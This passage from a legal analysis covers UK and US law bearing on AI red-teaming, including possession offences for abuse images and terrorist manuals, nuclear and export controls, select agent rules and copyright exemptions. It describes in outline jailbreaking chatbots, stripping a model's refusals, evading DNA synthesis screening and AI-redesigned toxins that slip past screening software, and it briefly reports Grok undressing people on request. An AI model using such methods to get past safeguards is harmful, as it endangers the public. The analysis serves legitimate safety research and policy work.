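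The protocol is voluntary and cannot change the criminal law, so it is not a safe harbour. A company that follows every recommendation still commits an offence if its red team generates an abuse image without authorisation. Following the protocol might help in other ways, for instance by showing that the company took the risk seriously.

In January 2026 an MP asked the government to make the recommendations compulsory. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, made no commitment but replied that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had signed up to the principles of earlier versions, and that "no option is off the table" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

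### Whether testing should be compulsory

The NSPCC, a British children's charity, supported the testing defence but wanted testing to be mandatory for companies. The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery* reports that Rani Govender, a policy manager at the charity, said developers must build in child safety from the start.

The best argument for a duty to test is that permission helps only companies that want to test. Developers with good safeguards are likely to apply for authorisation, but a careless company can ignore the scheme without breaking any testing rule. Grok's image surge in January 2026 illustrates this. Most of the images at issue showed adults in underwear or swimwear, and xAI could lawfully have discovered that Grok would undress people on request by testing it with photographs of consenting staff.

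A duty to test would also create problems. Until testers were authorised, it would require companies to commit a crime. After that, it would greatly increase the number of people allowed to generate abuse images, since hundreds of small developers would need permission, secure storage and support for their staff. An offender would find it easier to get a job at one of them than at the IWF. Parliament could reduce this risk by requiring developers to submit their models to a few authorised bodies instead of testing them in-house. Those bodies would need enough money and staff to avoid delaying releases, and they would still have no practical way to test models uploaded anonymously from abroad.

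The government has shown little interest in compulsory testing. In January Narayan gave much the same answer to a second question about compulsory testing for CSAM, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May a group of child-protection organisations asked for "legal requirements for robust product testing" of AI chatbots in IWF's *Growing up in the online world* (2026). In December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory independent testing of the most advanced AI models in general. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his concern that rules imposed by Britain alone could restrict access to technology developed overseas.

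That concern seems weaker for child abuse images than for AI risks in general, because the largest developers have already promised to work on the problem. But it points to a limit of any British scheme. Many leading image models come from American companies, and British authorisation is no defence in an American court. A Californian company would have to run the test in the UK, keep the images there and send its American engineers a written description of what went wrong. If an engineer in California opened the logged images, he could be guilty of receiving them under federal law, which carries a minimum sentence of five years.

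### Researchers outside the scheme

Section 111 uses the word "persons", so an individual academic or journalist could in principle receive authorisation. But AISI has referred to a small number of organisations, which suggests that few will. Fees could discourage university teams, and the conditions may be written for organisations with a secure building and a staff counsellor.

Starting with a short list of authorised testers is sensible. After *Atkins*, courts had to decide after the fact whether a researcher was genuine. Officials can now check a tester's background, plan and storage before the first prompt. They can do this carefully for ten organisations but probably not for a thousand individuals. One authorised tester who turned out to be an offender could also end political support for the scheme.

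The public may learn little from tests done under this defence. A developer that tests its own model has a commercial reason to keep quiet about a bad result, and sections 111 and 112 do not require anyone to publish. The IWF and similar charities are more independent, but they need a developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Under the Act, ministers could require authorised testers to report serious failures to AISI or Ofcom, or could let a university team work inside an authorised organisation, but they do not have to do either.

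Everyone else remains subject to the law set out in *Bowden* and *Atkins*. Independent researchers can test proxies, and they can argue that they had a legitimate reason for keeping an image they came across. They might also use the image-free test for adaptors that Suriyakumar and colleagues developed with Thorn, according to MIT's article about it. In the UK, using that test will become risky once section 46A is in force, because the researcher has to possess the suspect adaptor to run it, and an adaptor made for CSAM is itself a CSA image-generator.

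## Terrorist manuals, weapons information and export controls

In the United Kingdom, merely keeping an attack manual can be a crime. The testing power does not cover terrorism offences, so someone who gets a chatbot to write such a manual has to rely on a defence that Parliament wrote for other people. American law mostly punishes people who pass weapons information on for a bad purpose, though it is stricter about nuclear secrets and about sharing some technology with foreigners.

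### Section 58 and the reasonable excuse

Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such material online and raised the maximum sentence from ten years to fifteen. A "reasonable excuse" is a defence.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, interpreted the section in *Regina v G; Regina v J* (2009). G, a prisoner with paranoid schizophrenia, had prepared plans to bomb a local army centre and said he had done it to upset the prison officers. J had digital material on terrorist training and gave several excuses for it. According to 5KBW's barristers' note on the case, *R v G; R v J*, J pleaded guilty to four counts but withdrew his pleas after an appeal ruling in another case. The trial judge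 read that ruling as requiring the prosecution to prove a terrorist purpose whenever the accused offered a reasonable excuse.

The Lords disagreed and held that the prosecution need not prove a terrorist purpose, but they limited the offence in two other ways. The information must by its nature be designed to give practical help to a terrorist, so a railway timetable does not count, and the accused must know what sort of information they have. But an excuse must be objectively reasonable, and the Lords held that a wish to annoy prison officers was not a reasonable excuse.

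The defence is still more generous than the ones for abuse images. The accused only has to produce enough evidence to raise the excuse, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The defence covers making a record as well as keeping one, so a tester with a good reason does not face the gap that *Bowden* left for people who make indecent images.

The 2019 amendment gave examples of a reasonable excuse. A person has one if they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the document contained such information, or if they acted for the purposes of journalism or academic research. The list is not exhaustive.

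### The arrests at Nottingham

In May 2008 Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student at the University of Nottingham, was preparing a doctoral proposal on terrorism. He downloaded an edited al-Qaeda training manual from a US government website and emailed it to Hicham Yezza, a friend in the university's administration who was helping him. A colleague found the file on Yezza's computer, and the university called the police. Officers arrested both men under terrorism law, held them for about a week and released them without charge.

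Nottinghamshire Police paid Sabir £20,000 in 2011 to settle his claim against the force. The authorities rearrested Yezza, an Algerian citizen, over his immigration status, and a court later jailed him for an immigration offence.

Both men had an obvious excuse, but the defence in section 58 is available only to "a person charged with an offence". Police need only reasonable suspicion to make an arrest, and a training manual on an administrator's computer can be enough. At the time, they could hold a terrorism suspect for up to 28 days without charge. The limit is now 14 days, compared with four for other serious crimes.

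The 2019 amendment would help Sabir at a trial. It would probably help Yezza too, because it depends on why a person has the material, not on their job. The police could still arrest both of them while checking their story.

Universities UK, which represents the country's universities, responded to this problem in 2012 with guidance advising them to register research on sensitive material, store the files on a secure server and name someone who could answer questions from the police. AI companies could easily do the same. The guidance has no legal force, but a researcher's colleague who finds a worrying file can check the register before calling the police.

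### Saving a model's answer

If a tester in London asks a chatbot to plan an attack and saves the plan it produces, that record may fall under section 58. Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation until November 2026, concluded in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025) that the section applies to attack advice that someone obtains from generative AI, even if they do not intend to carry out an attack.

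Hall thought that it would also apply to possessing a model specially adapted to give such advice. The user would still have to ask the model questions, but he saw no reason why the program itself could not count as useful information. But he thought it might be hard to prove that a person who uses a model over the internet possesses the whole of it. He also said that the offence of viewing material online would not cover every interaction with such a model.

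A red team that tests a hosted chatbot therefore faces legal risk mainly from its logs. A team that retrains a downloaded model on attack manuals, to see how easily a terrorist could do so, may commit the offence by keeping the model. It is less clear whether a team commits the offence if it only removes the model's general tendency to refuse requests, because the resulting model is not specially adapted for terrorism. Hall found that, without terrorist intent, developing a model that others could misuse is generally not an offence.

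A university researcher fits the 2019 examples well. A company's tester may not be doing "academic research", but a written protocol and a plan to repair the model would strongly support a reasonable excuse. Someone who jailbreaks chatbots at home for amusement and keeps the results is in a weaker position. Their reason is harmless, but so was G's, if he was telling the truth. There seems to be no reported case about an AI tester, so these are predictions.

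Prosecutors use the section against people who are not terrorists. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (2026), Hall describes it as a charge prosecutors bring when police find a manual, whatever the person's motivation. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three children at a dance class in Southport in 2024, was also convicted of possessing an al-Qaeda manual, although the authorities did not class the attack as terrorism. A terrorist-manual offence was the main charge against only eight of the 86 people prosecuted for terrorism-related offences in England and Wales that year. A tester who gives the police no other cause for suspicion is unlikely to be prosecuted, but that depends on prosecutors' judgement rather than the wording of the offence.

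The law may also expand. Hall considered a new offence of making or supplying a chatbot designed to produce terrorist content, and warned that a broad version would catch someone experimenting for satire. He preferred an offence aimed at programs designed to stir up hatred, and the government has agreed to look at one. A tester who builds such a chatbot to study it would need an exception.

### Why American law protects testers better

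The nearest federal equivalent in the United States is section 842(p) of Title 18, which Congress passed in 1999. It concerns explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, and it forbids a person to:

1. teach or distribute information about making or using such a weapon, intending that someone use it for a federal crime of violence;
2. teach or distribute it to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

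Section 842(p) carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, but neither part of it makes it a crime to have weapons instructions. A tester can prompt a model for such instructions, save the answer and show it to an engineer without violating the section, because the tester does not intend a crime and nobody involved is planning one.

Section 842(p)'s intent or knowledge requirement protects honest testers at an earlier stage than the British defence. In London, the saved answer alone can give the police grounds for an arrest, and the tester then explains why they had it. An American investigator who finds the same answer still needs evidence of the tester's intent or knowledge. If Sabir and Yezza had been in Michigan, their emails about a doctoral proposal would have been evidence that they had committed no crime under section 842(p).

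Requiring intent means police can do less about someone who collects manuals but has not yet revealed a plan, which is one reason for having a possession offence. Section 842(p) also does little to discourage careless publication. A researcher who posts a model's complete answer online only to embarrass the developer probably lacks the required intent, even if a bomber later reads it. But unlike abuse images, weapons instructions cause harm only when somebody uses them, so it makes more sense to base the crime on intent.

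### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data or how, so on the government's reading, a design is secret from the moment a private citizen works it out. Lawyers call this idea "born secret". The same reasoning would apply to an AI model's output.

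The main test of this idea came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily banned publication. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the ban was constitutional.

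The criminal penalties are narrower than the definition. They mainly apply to people who communicate Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that somebody will use it that way. A tester who keeps a model's answer inside the company probably commits neither offence. Publishing an accurate answer is much riskier, because the tester should expect that a foreign government might read it.

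Secrecy also makes test results hard to interpret. A tester without a clearance usually cannot tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct, and an expert with a clearance may know but is not free to confirm it. A company working alone might therefore learn that its model gives confident answers about bombs without learning whether they are correct.

Anthropic dealt with this by having the government do the testing. From April 2024, it let the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, test its Claude models in a top-secret environment where government specialists could ask the sensitive questions and judge the answers. The agency then gave Anthropic a less sensitive list of warning signs, which the company used to build a classifier that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. In August 2025, Anthropic announced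 that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests and that the company had begun using it on conversations with Claude.

The division of labour let Anthropic build a filter without learning the secrets behind it. But it depended on an agency with the time and willingness to help, and a university team with a downloaded model has no right to that help. Outsiders also cannot check how dangerous the original answers were.

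### When telling a colleague is an export

Two main sets of American export rules can apply to a model's output. The Commerce Department's rules cover dual-use technology, and the State Department's cover military technology. Both apply to information as well as goods. Emailing controlled technical information to another country is an export, and so is showing it to a foreign national inside the United States, which the Commerce rules call a "deemed export". Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign for this purpose, but a French engineer on a work visa does. An American tester who shows her a log containing controlled technology has exported it to France.

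Whether sharing a model's output requires an export licence depends on the information and the recipient's country. Most output is not controlled, even when it looks alarming, because export control lists cover specific technology for making or using particular items. But people who share controlled information can be prosecuted. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, partly because he had given Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to data from a US Air Force drone project. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The criminal offence requires a wilful violation, but the government can impose civil fines for an honest mistake.

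The Commerce rules have two exclusions that matter to testers:

- Published information, which is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on.
- Fundamental research, which means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the researchers intend to publish and have not agreed to restrict for commercial or national security reasons.

Companies can use both exclusions. But the State Department's version of the second covers only research at American universities and colleges, so a company that tests a model for military technology cannot rely on it.

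An answer that repeats a public textbook is published information, but one that combines public facts into a new method may not be, and testers often cannot tell which kind they have. The exclusions also favour researchers who publish everything. Researchers who intend to put a result online can usually discuss it with foreign colleagues first, but if they decide it is too dangerous to release, they may lose both exclusions and may then need a licence to ask a foreign expert whether it is dangerous.

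### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on such a discovery. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

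Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous results. In July it published two attacks that its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped find, one on a proposed signature scheme and the other on a weakened version of a common cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither affected any system in use. In November the company had a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the post-quantum standards. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), it showed this attack to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing it. The company thus rightly held back more as the possible harm increased, but no law specified how much to withhold at each level of risk.

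No law clearly required either company to report the December findings. Holding them was also legal, because possessing a mathematical result is not an offence and cryptography has no equivalent of Restricted Data. The First Amendment would probably have protected publication, so the companies' restraint was largely voluntary.

Several existing channels only partly fitted the case. Procedures for disclosing software flaws assume that some company can repair the product, but nobody owns the mathematics that thousands of products share. A 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information came closer, because it protected companies from lawsuits when they reported security vulnerabilities to the federal government in the prescribed way. But it was not a defence to every criminal charge, and Congress let it lapse for several weeks in 2025 before temporarily reviving it.

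Consulting a foreign cryptographer might have been an export, although telling the US government was not. The companies could not say their methods were published, and because they had decided to withhold them, they could not easily claim the exclusion for fundamental research. Anthropic's published lattice results do not raise these problems.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the companies' conduct to the White House Accord. The Accord is a set of safety commitments that six American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had signed on September 29. But the commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

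Cryptographers had a similar dispute with the US government after a National Security Agency (NSA) employee warned in 1977 that presenting their papers at international meetings might break arms export rules. The dispute led to a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the agency for review before publishing them. This system is a possible model for AI findings, though a reviewer that also spies on foreign communications has an interest in keeping some weaknesses secret.

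Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the private channel worked in 2026, because the companies say they reported promptly but are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. The public announcements went badly. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the warning concerned Anthropic's lattice paper. Caputo and colleagues report that even security experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. Three days after the NSA's warning, a joint statement from several agencies cleared up some of the confusion by saying there was no immediate and widespread threat.

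Anthropic and OpenAI at least had lawyers and knew whom to call. A graduate student who found the same weakness with a public model would be just as free to keep or publish it. But she might break the export rules if she took the more cautious step of privately emailing the details to a trusted professor in another country.

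## Biosecurity rules for holding and testing dangerous material

Anyone who keeps a dangerous germ in the United States needs a peaceful purpose, and must also register with the government if the germ is among the most dangerous. Unlike the law on child abuse images, these rules include a detailed exemption for people who come across forbidden material at work and report it. The rules mostly don't apply to AI-generated text.

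### Purpose and registration

Section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code contains two offences that depend on purpose. Someone who develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. Someone who knowingly possesses one "of a type or in a quantity" that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies faces up to ten years. Peaceful purposes include protective work and "bona fide research".

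The lack of justification is part of the second offence, so the prosecution presumably has to prove it. Lawrence Matthews, the journalist who was not allowed to tell a jury why he had abuse images, could have given his reasons if he had been charged with this offence for having bacteria.

Section 175b covers "select agents", a list of several dozen pathogens and toxins that the government considers a severe threat. A person who knowingly possesses one without the required registration, or gives one to somebody they have reasonable cause to believe is unregistered, faces up to five years in prison, even if their purpose is good. Some people may not have select agents at all, including anyone convicted of a serious crime and anyone who uses illegal drugs.

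Registration is demanding. According to eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the online edition of the federal regulations, a certificate lasts at most three years and covers one location, specific agents and specific activities. The Attorney General assesses the security risk of the applicant and the official responsible for compliance. That official must work on site and arrange an inspection every year. The government can refuse an applicant whom a law enforcement agency reasonably suspects of involvement in terrorism, even without a conviction.

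The law on smallpox is stricter still. Section 175c sets a minimum sentence of 25 years for making or possessing the virus, and exempts only work by or under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) explain in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that the section's definition of the virus arguably includes the harmless one used in the smallpox vaccine. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended repealing the section for that reason, but it remains law. Anyone drafting a strict possession offence risks the same problem, because a loose definition can catch people doing protective work.

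### When a laboratory finds a listed agent

The regulations exempt laboratories that find a select agent in a specimen sent to them for diagnosis, because hospital laboratories cannot know in advance what is in a patient's blood. Some might stop looking for plague bacteria if finding them were a crime.

Suppose an unregistered hospital laboratory identifies plague in a sample. It must do the following:

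1. Secure the material against theft, loss or release from the moment of identification.
2. Report the finding immediately by telephone, fax or email to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department's inspection service. It must also tell whoever supplied the specimen, and any other authority that the law requires.
3. Send in APHIS/CDC Form 4, which records the identification, within seven calendar days, and keep a copy for three years.
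4. Destroy the material on site by a recognised method, or transfer it, also within seven calendar days of identifying it.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Information for Clinical/Diagnostic Laboratories, Healthcare Facilities, and Other Entities Not Registered* adds that the programme must approve a transfer in advance, on Form 2. The laboratory must report missing material immediately and submit Form 3 within seven days.

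Laboratories must immediately report a short list of agents that includes plague, anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. For other agents, they must report by telephone, fax or email and send Form 4 within seven days. They have 30 days to destroy or transfer botulinum toxin and certain staphylococcal toxins.

Section 175b does not cover agents that the regulations exempt, so a laboratory that meets these conditions does not commit the offence. This is better for the laboratory than an affirmative defence. But if a scientist keeps the culture for a future paper, the exemption ends, and on the eighth day the laboratory may be possessing a select agent illegally.

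The American defence for people with fewer than three abuse images is much less useful than the laboratory rule. The defence only requires people to act promptly, whereas the laboratory has a fixed deadline that starts when it identifies what it has. The laboratory can also handle any number of specimens and, with approval, send one to a registered laboratory that can check the result.

Another exemption covers proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends a laboratory a sample to find out whether its staff can identify what is in it. A laboratory that receives a select agent this way has 90 days from receipt to report it on Form 4 and to destroy or transfer it. This is the closest the select agent rules come to red-teaming. The exemption lets the laboratory hold the sample but does not let anyone make a new pathogen to see whether it can be done.

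Reporting a problem does not protect people from prosecution for other offences that investigators find. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Prosecutors charged him with lying to the FBI about the vials and with dozens of other offences. A jury acquitted him of lying but convicted him of financial offences and of sending plague samples to Tanzania without the right permit. He received a two-year prison sentence.

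### Why the rules mostly do not reach text

The select agent rules cover organisms, toxins and some nucleic acids (DNA and RNA). They define nucleic acids as molecules, so a computer file containing a virus's genetic sequence is not a select agent. A tester can ask a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen and save the answer without registering, although terrorism and export laws may apply to the text.

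Biosecurity rules become relevant if a tester wants to know whether a model's biological instructions are correct. Anyone can check a generated picture by looking at it. An expert can often judge whether biological instructions are plausible, but proving that they work may require making the pathogen, which requires registration if it is a select agent. Biosecurity researchers have dealt with this problem by testing safeguards with harmless substitutes or entirely on computers.

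### Ordering pieces of the 1918 influenza virus

Researchers can order DNA from companies that make it from a written sequence. Many of these companies screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of known threats and checking who the customer is. American companies have mostly done this voluntarily.

Epstein and colleagues recount an early test of the system. In 2006, a reporter for the British newspaper the *Guardian* invented a company and had a small piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. He had consulted scientists on how to make the piece as harmless as possible.

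A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later ran a much larger test, described in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026). The team sent 38 companies orders for pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and also ordered pieces of the gene for ricin, a poison, from some of them. They disguised the orders lightly enough that screening in line with US government guidance should still have caught them. They ordered under a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology, and the delivery address was the office of a nonprofit with no laboratory.

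Of the 38 companies, 36 sent the DNA. According to a commentary in DC Journal, they included 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen orders. Only one of the 36 asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work. It asked because it had noticed the ricin, and it sent the influenza pieces without comment.

Together the companies supplied enough material for the whole virus. The team did not assemble it, but used harmless substitutes that behave the same way in the laboratory to show that the pieces could be joined. Joining the real pieces could have produced a select agent, which the team was not registered to hold. Making a live virus would have required further, more difficult work, so the test shows that the materials were easy to buy but does not show that an untrained person could start a pandemic.

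The FBI's role is less certain than some accounts suggest. The Genetic Literacy Project (2024) and DC Journal both say that the FBI supervised the experiment. Edison and colleagues say only that they placed the orders with "the explicit awareness of law enforcement", without naming an agency. Law enforcement's awareness makes an arrest less likely, but it is not a legal defence. The team's main protection was that the individual pieces were legal to buy and own.

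The team's contacts in law enforcement later said they would speak to each company. Several weeks after those conversations should have taken place, it sent new orders, this time without disguise, to eight American companies outside the consortium. All eight sent influenza pieces without asking for authorisation or checking the customer's identity.

The consortium called the study misleading. According to Epstein and colleagues, it argued that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. This is hard to reconcile with the pseudonym and the nonprofit's address. But Edison and colleagues concede that they usually could not tell whether a company had missed the dangerous sequence or had noticed it and sent it anyway. Several consortium members told them they had noticed the sequence,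 but sent the pieces because each was legal and harmless on its own. Refusing would have lost them customers to less careful competitors.

The result is therefore better evidence about the law and the market than about the quality of screening software. (The team also had an interest in the outcome, since their MIT laboratory launched a free screening system that the paper recommends.)

The team disclosed its findings to the companies privately and waited more than 90 days before publishing, as security researchers often do. The paper gives totals without identifying the companies that sent DNA. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, similarly want disclosures to make it hard for an attacker to tell which company might fill a dangerous order.

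Edison and colleagues propose extending the select agent rules to the DNA pieces, with a simpler online registration than whole pathogens need. A researcher would log in, enter the sequence and describe the project, and the DNA company could check the registration automatically. The change would also make it illegal for an unregistered team to run the test that Edison and colleagues ran. They want regular tests of the companies to be compulsory, but the rules would then have to specify who could run them.

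### Microsoft's test of AI-designed proteins

The 1918 test used the DNA of a known virus, whereas Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues tested whether AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software no longer recognised the DNA encoding them. They published the results in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The team included people from DNA companies and developers of screening software.

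The researchers chose 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, and used openly available AI design tools to write more than 70,000 altered versions. They then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening systems, which reliably caught the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. The researchers worked with developers to improve the systems and repeated the test. Epstein and colleagues report that the improved software flagged all but 3% of the malicious sequences most likely to work, according to computer predictions.

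Microsoft's researchers ran the whole test on computers. Nobody ordered the DNA or made the proteins, which kept the work outside the select agent rules. As a result, the researchers could not determine how many of the redesigned proteins would be harmful. Unlike the MIT team, they also could not learn whether a company's staff would act on a warning from the software.

Publishing the study raised another problem. Other scientists needed the data to check the result and improve their software, but the same data could help an attacker. The researchers gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that also develops free screening software. It controls access as follows:

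- A researcher applies and explains who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. IBBIS reviews the application.
- The material is in tiers according to how much harm it could do, so an applicant can receive a summary without receiving the full data or the software.
- Successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material, which includes a promise of confidentiality.
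- IBBIS can release material more widely if the danger passes, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

*Science* accepted this arrangement in place of its usual requirement to make data available, and Microsoft provided money to keep it running. The paper still outlines the methods and reports the main results.

IBBIS is not neutral, because it took part in the study and makes its own screening software. Someone who wants the data to criticise that software has to apply to IBBIS. An independent appeal process would help. The agreement is also only a contract, so IBBIS's approval would not excuse a researcher from needing an export licence or protect them from prosecution.

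### Official tests under the new screening policy

Officials have planned tests of DNA screening before. According to Epstein and colleagues, President Biden's 2023 order on AI directed the Department of Homeland Security to develop them, but the department had not done so when President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that said they screened. Trump cancelled it in May 2025 and told officials to replace it by August.

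The White House issued the replacement policy on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life science research must buy synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines from certified suppliers. Suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with approved software, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

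Under the policy, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will also red-team both the software and the suppliers, so companies will no longer certify themselves. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts NIST will have enough money for all its new duties. Kevin Esvelt, who led the MIT team, welcomed the policy but objected that it covers only people with federal funding.

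A university might even find it harder to run its own test under the policy. A federally funded team that ordered DNA from an uncertified company to see whether it screened its customers might break the purchasing rule. If one researcher violates that rule, the whole institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years. NIST could prevent this problem by approving outside tests in advance.

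Two bills pending in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening beyond federally funded research. NTI wants Congress to combine them and to authorise NIST to test screening software, including with AI-designed sequences. That would give official testers clear authority, but it is uncertain whether either bill would protect an outside team like the one at MIT. Either bill would have to be reintroduced if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

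Industry might accept protection for outside testers if it helped shape the rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry support among the reasons that screening laws have gained momentum. After the MIT test, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) planned its own tests of DNA companies for 2024 and 2025. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* says that companies, law enforcement and security agencies would help shape the design. Their involvement makes a dispute over the test's fairness less likely, but companies that expect a test may screen more carefully than usual.

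### What could work for AI outputs

The diagnostic laboratory's deadline would be easy to adapt for people who find illegal AI output by accident. A law could give them seven days to secure the file, report it, and either delete it or hand it to an approved organisation. The law would have to define when the period starts, because a testing log can contain thousands of images that nobody has looked at. The period could reasonably start when a person or a detection tool flags the image. Planned tests need longer, as proficiency testing does, because developers have to study the failure and check the fix.

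Secure storage rules are harder to adapt to AI outputs because a thief can copy a file without removing the original, whereas a stolen vial would be missing from the freezer. Rules for AI outputs would therefore need to control and record who opens each file, as well as where it is kept. Deleting a log is also less conclusive than sterilising a culture, because backups may survive and anyone with the same model may be able to produce the output again.

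Registration would suit companies and established research groups. The select agent certificate is a good precedent because it covers named activities as well as named people, and the UK could attach similar conditions to its authorisations for testers. But a certificate tied to one building doesn't suit a model that runs on any laptop. The lighter registration that Edison and colleagues propose for pieces of DNA would be more practical for a small university team. It would involve a named person, a described project and an automatic check.

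Section 175's wording on quantity could also be a useful model. A rule that allowed only as many illegal images as a protective purpose reasonably justifies would let a tester measure how often a filter fails, but would not protect someone who generated 50,000. The rule would be too vague for a cautious company to rely on alone, which is a reason to combine it with registration.

IBBIS's tiers would work well for model outputs about pathogens or software flaws, which are usually legal to possess. A developer could publish how often its model failed, give trusted researchers the prompts, and reserve the most dangerous answers for a few experts. For child abuse images, publishing the failure rate would be the only straightforward step in the United States. Working prompts might help offenders, and an outside expert who received the images could be committing a crime even under a signed agreement.

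## Security research under hacking and copyright law

In the United States, two safe harbours protect computer security researchers who look for flaws in other people's software. One is an exemption from the copyright law against breaking digital locks. The other is a promise by federal prosecutors not to charge these researchers with hacking. Both use nearly the same definition of good faith. Since 2023, supporters of AI red-teaming have tried, with limited success, to extend these safe harbours to tests for bias, sexual content and other harmful output.

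### The ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is a copyrighted work, so a researcher who decrypts the program in her own car to look for flaws may break this law even if she never makes an illegal copy. Anyone harmed by the circumvention can sue her, typically for between $200 and $2,500 per act. Circumvention is a crime only if she acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and the maximum sentence for a first offence is five years.

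Congress expected the ban to block some legitimate uses, so every three years people can ask the Copyright Office for exemptions. They have to show that the ban is harming lawful uses of a kind of work, or probably will within the next three years. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress. The Librarian then issues the rule. Each exemption lapses after three years unless the Librarian renews it. An exemption covers breaking the lock but not supplying others with tools to do so.

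The first exemptions for security research were narrow. The Librarian allowed tests of flaws caused by copy protection on music CDs in 2006, and on video games in 2010. A broader exemption followed in 2015, for a short list of products that included voting machines, cars and implanted medical devices. Later rules dropped the list. The current exemption protects "good-faith security research", which has four elements:

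1. The researcher accesses the program solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith.
2. She works in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
3. She uses what she learns primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of device or the people who use it.
4. She does not use or keep the information in a way that makes copyright infringement easier.

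The researcher must also have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the owner or operator of the computer. The exemption is not a defence under any other law.

The definition sets no requirements for who the researcher is, so a hobbyist qualifies on the same terms as a professor. Neither has to register, which also makes the exemption useful to independent researchers.

### The request to exempt AI research

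The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes the first request for an AI exemption. The petitioner, Jonathan Weiss, wanted researchers to be allowed to bypass access controls on generative AI models solely to study bias. HackerOne, a company that pays outside researchers to test its clients' software, and the Hacking Policy Council wanted the exemption to cover research on other harmful output too. One of the council's examples was manipulating a model into producing synthetic child abuse material.

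*Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) contains the full text of the Hacking Policy Council's proposed exemption. It follows the security exemption closely but replaces security flaws with "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". Researchers would have had to use their results primarily to make the AI system more trustworthy. Like the security exemption, it would not have been a defence under other laws, so it would not have made it legal to test whether a system produces abuse images.

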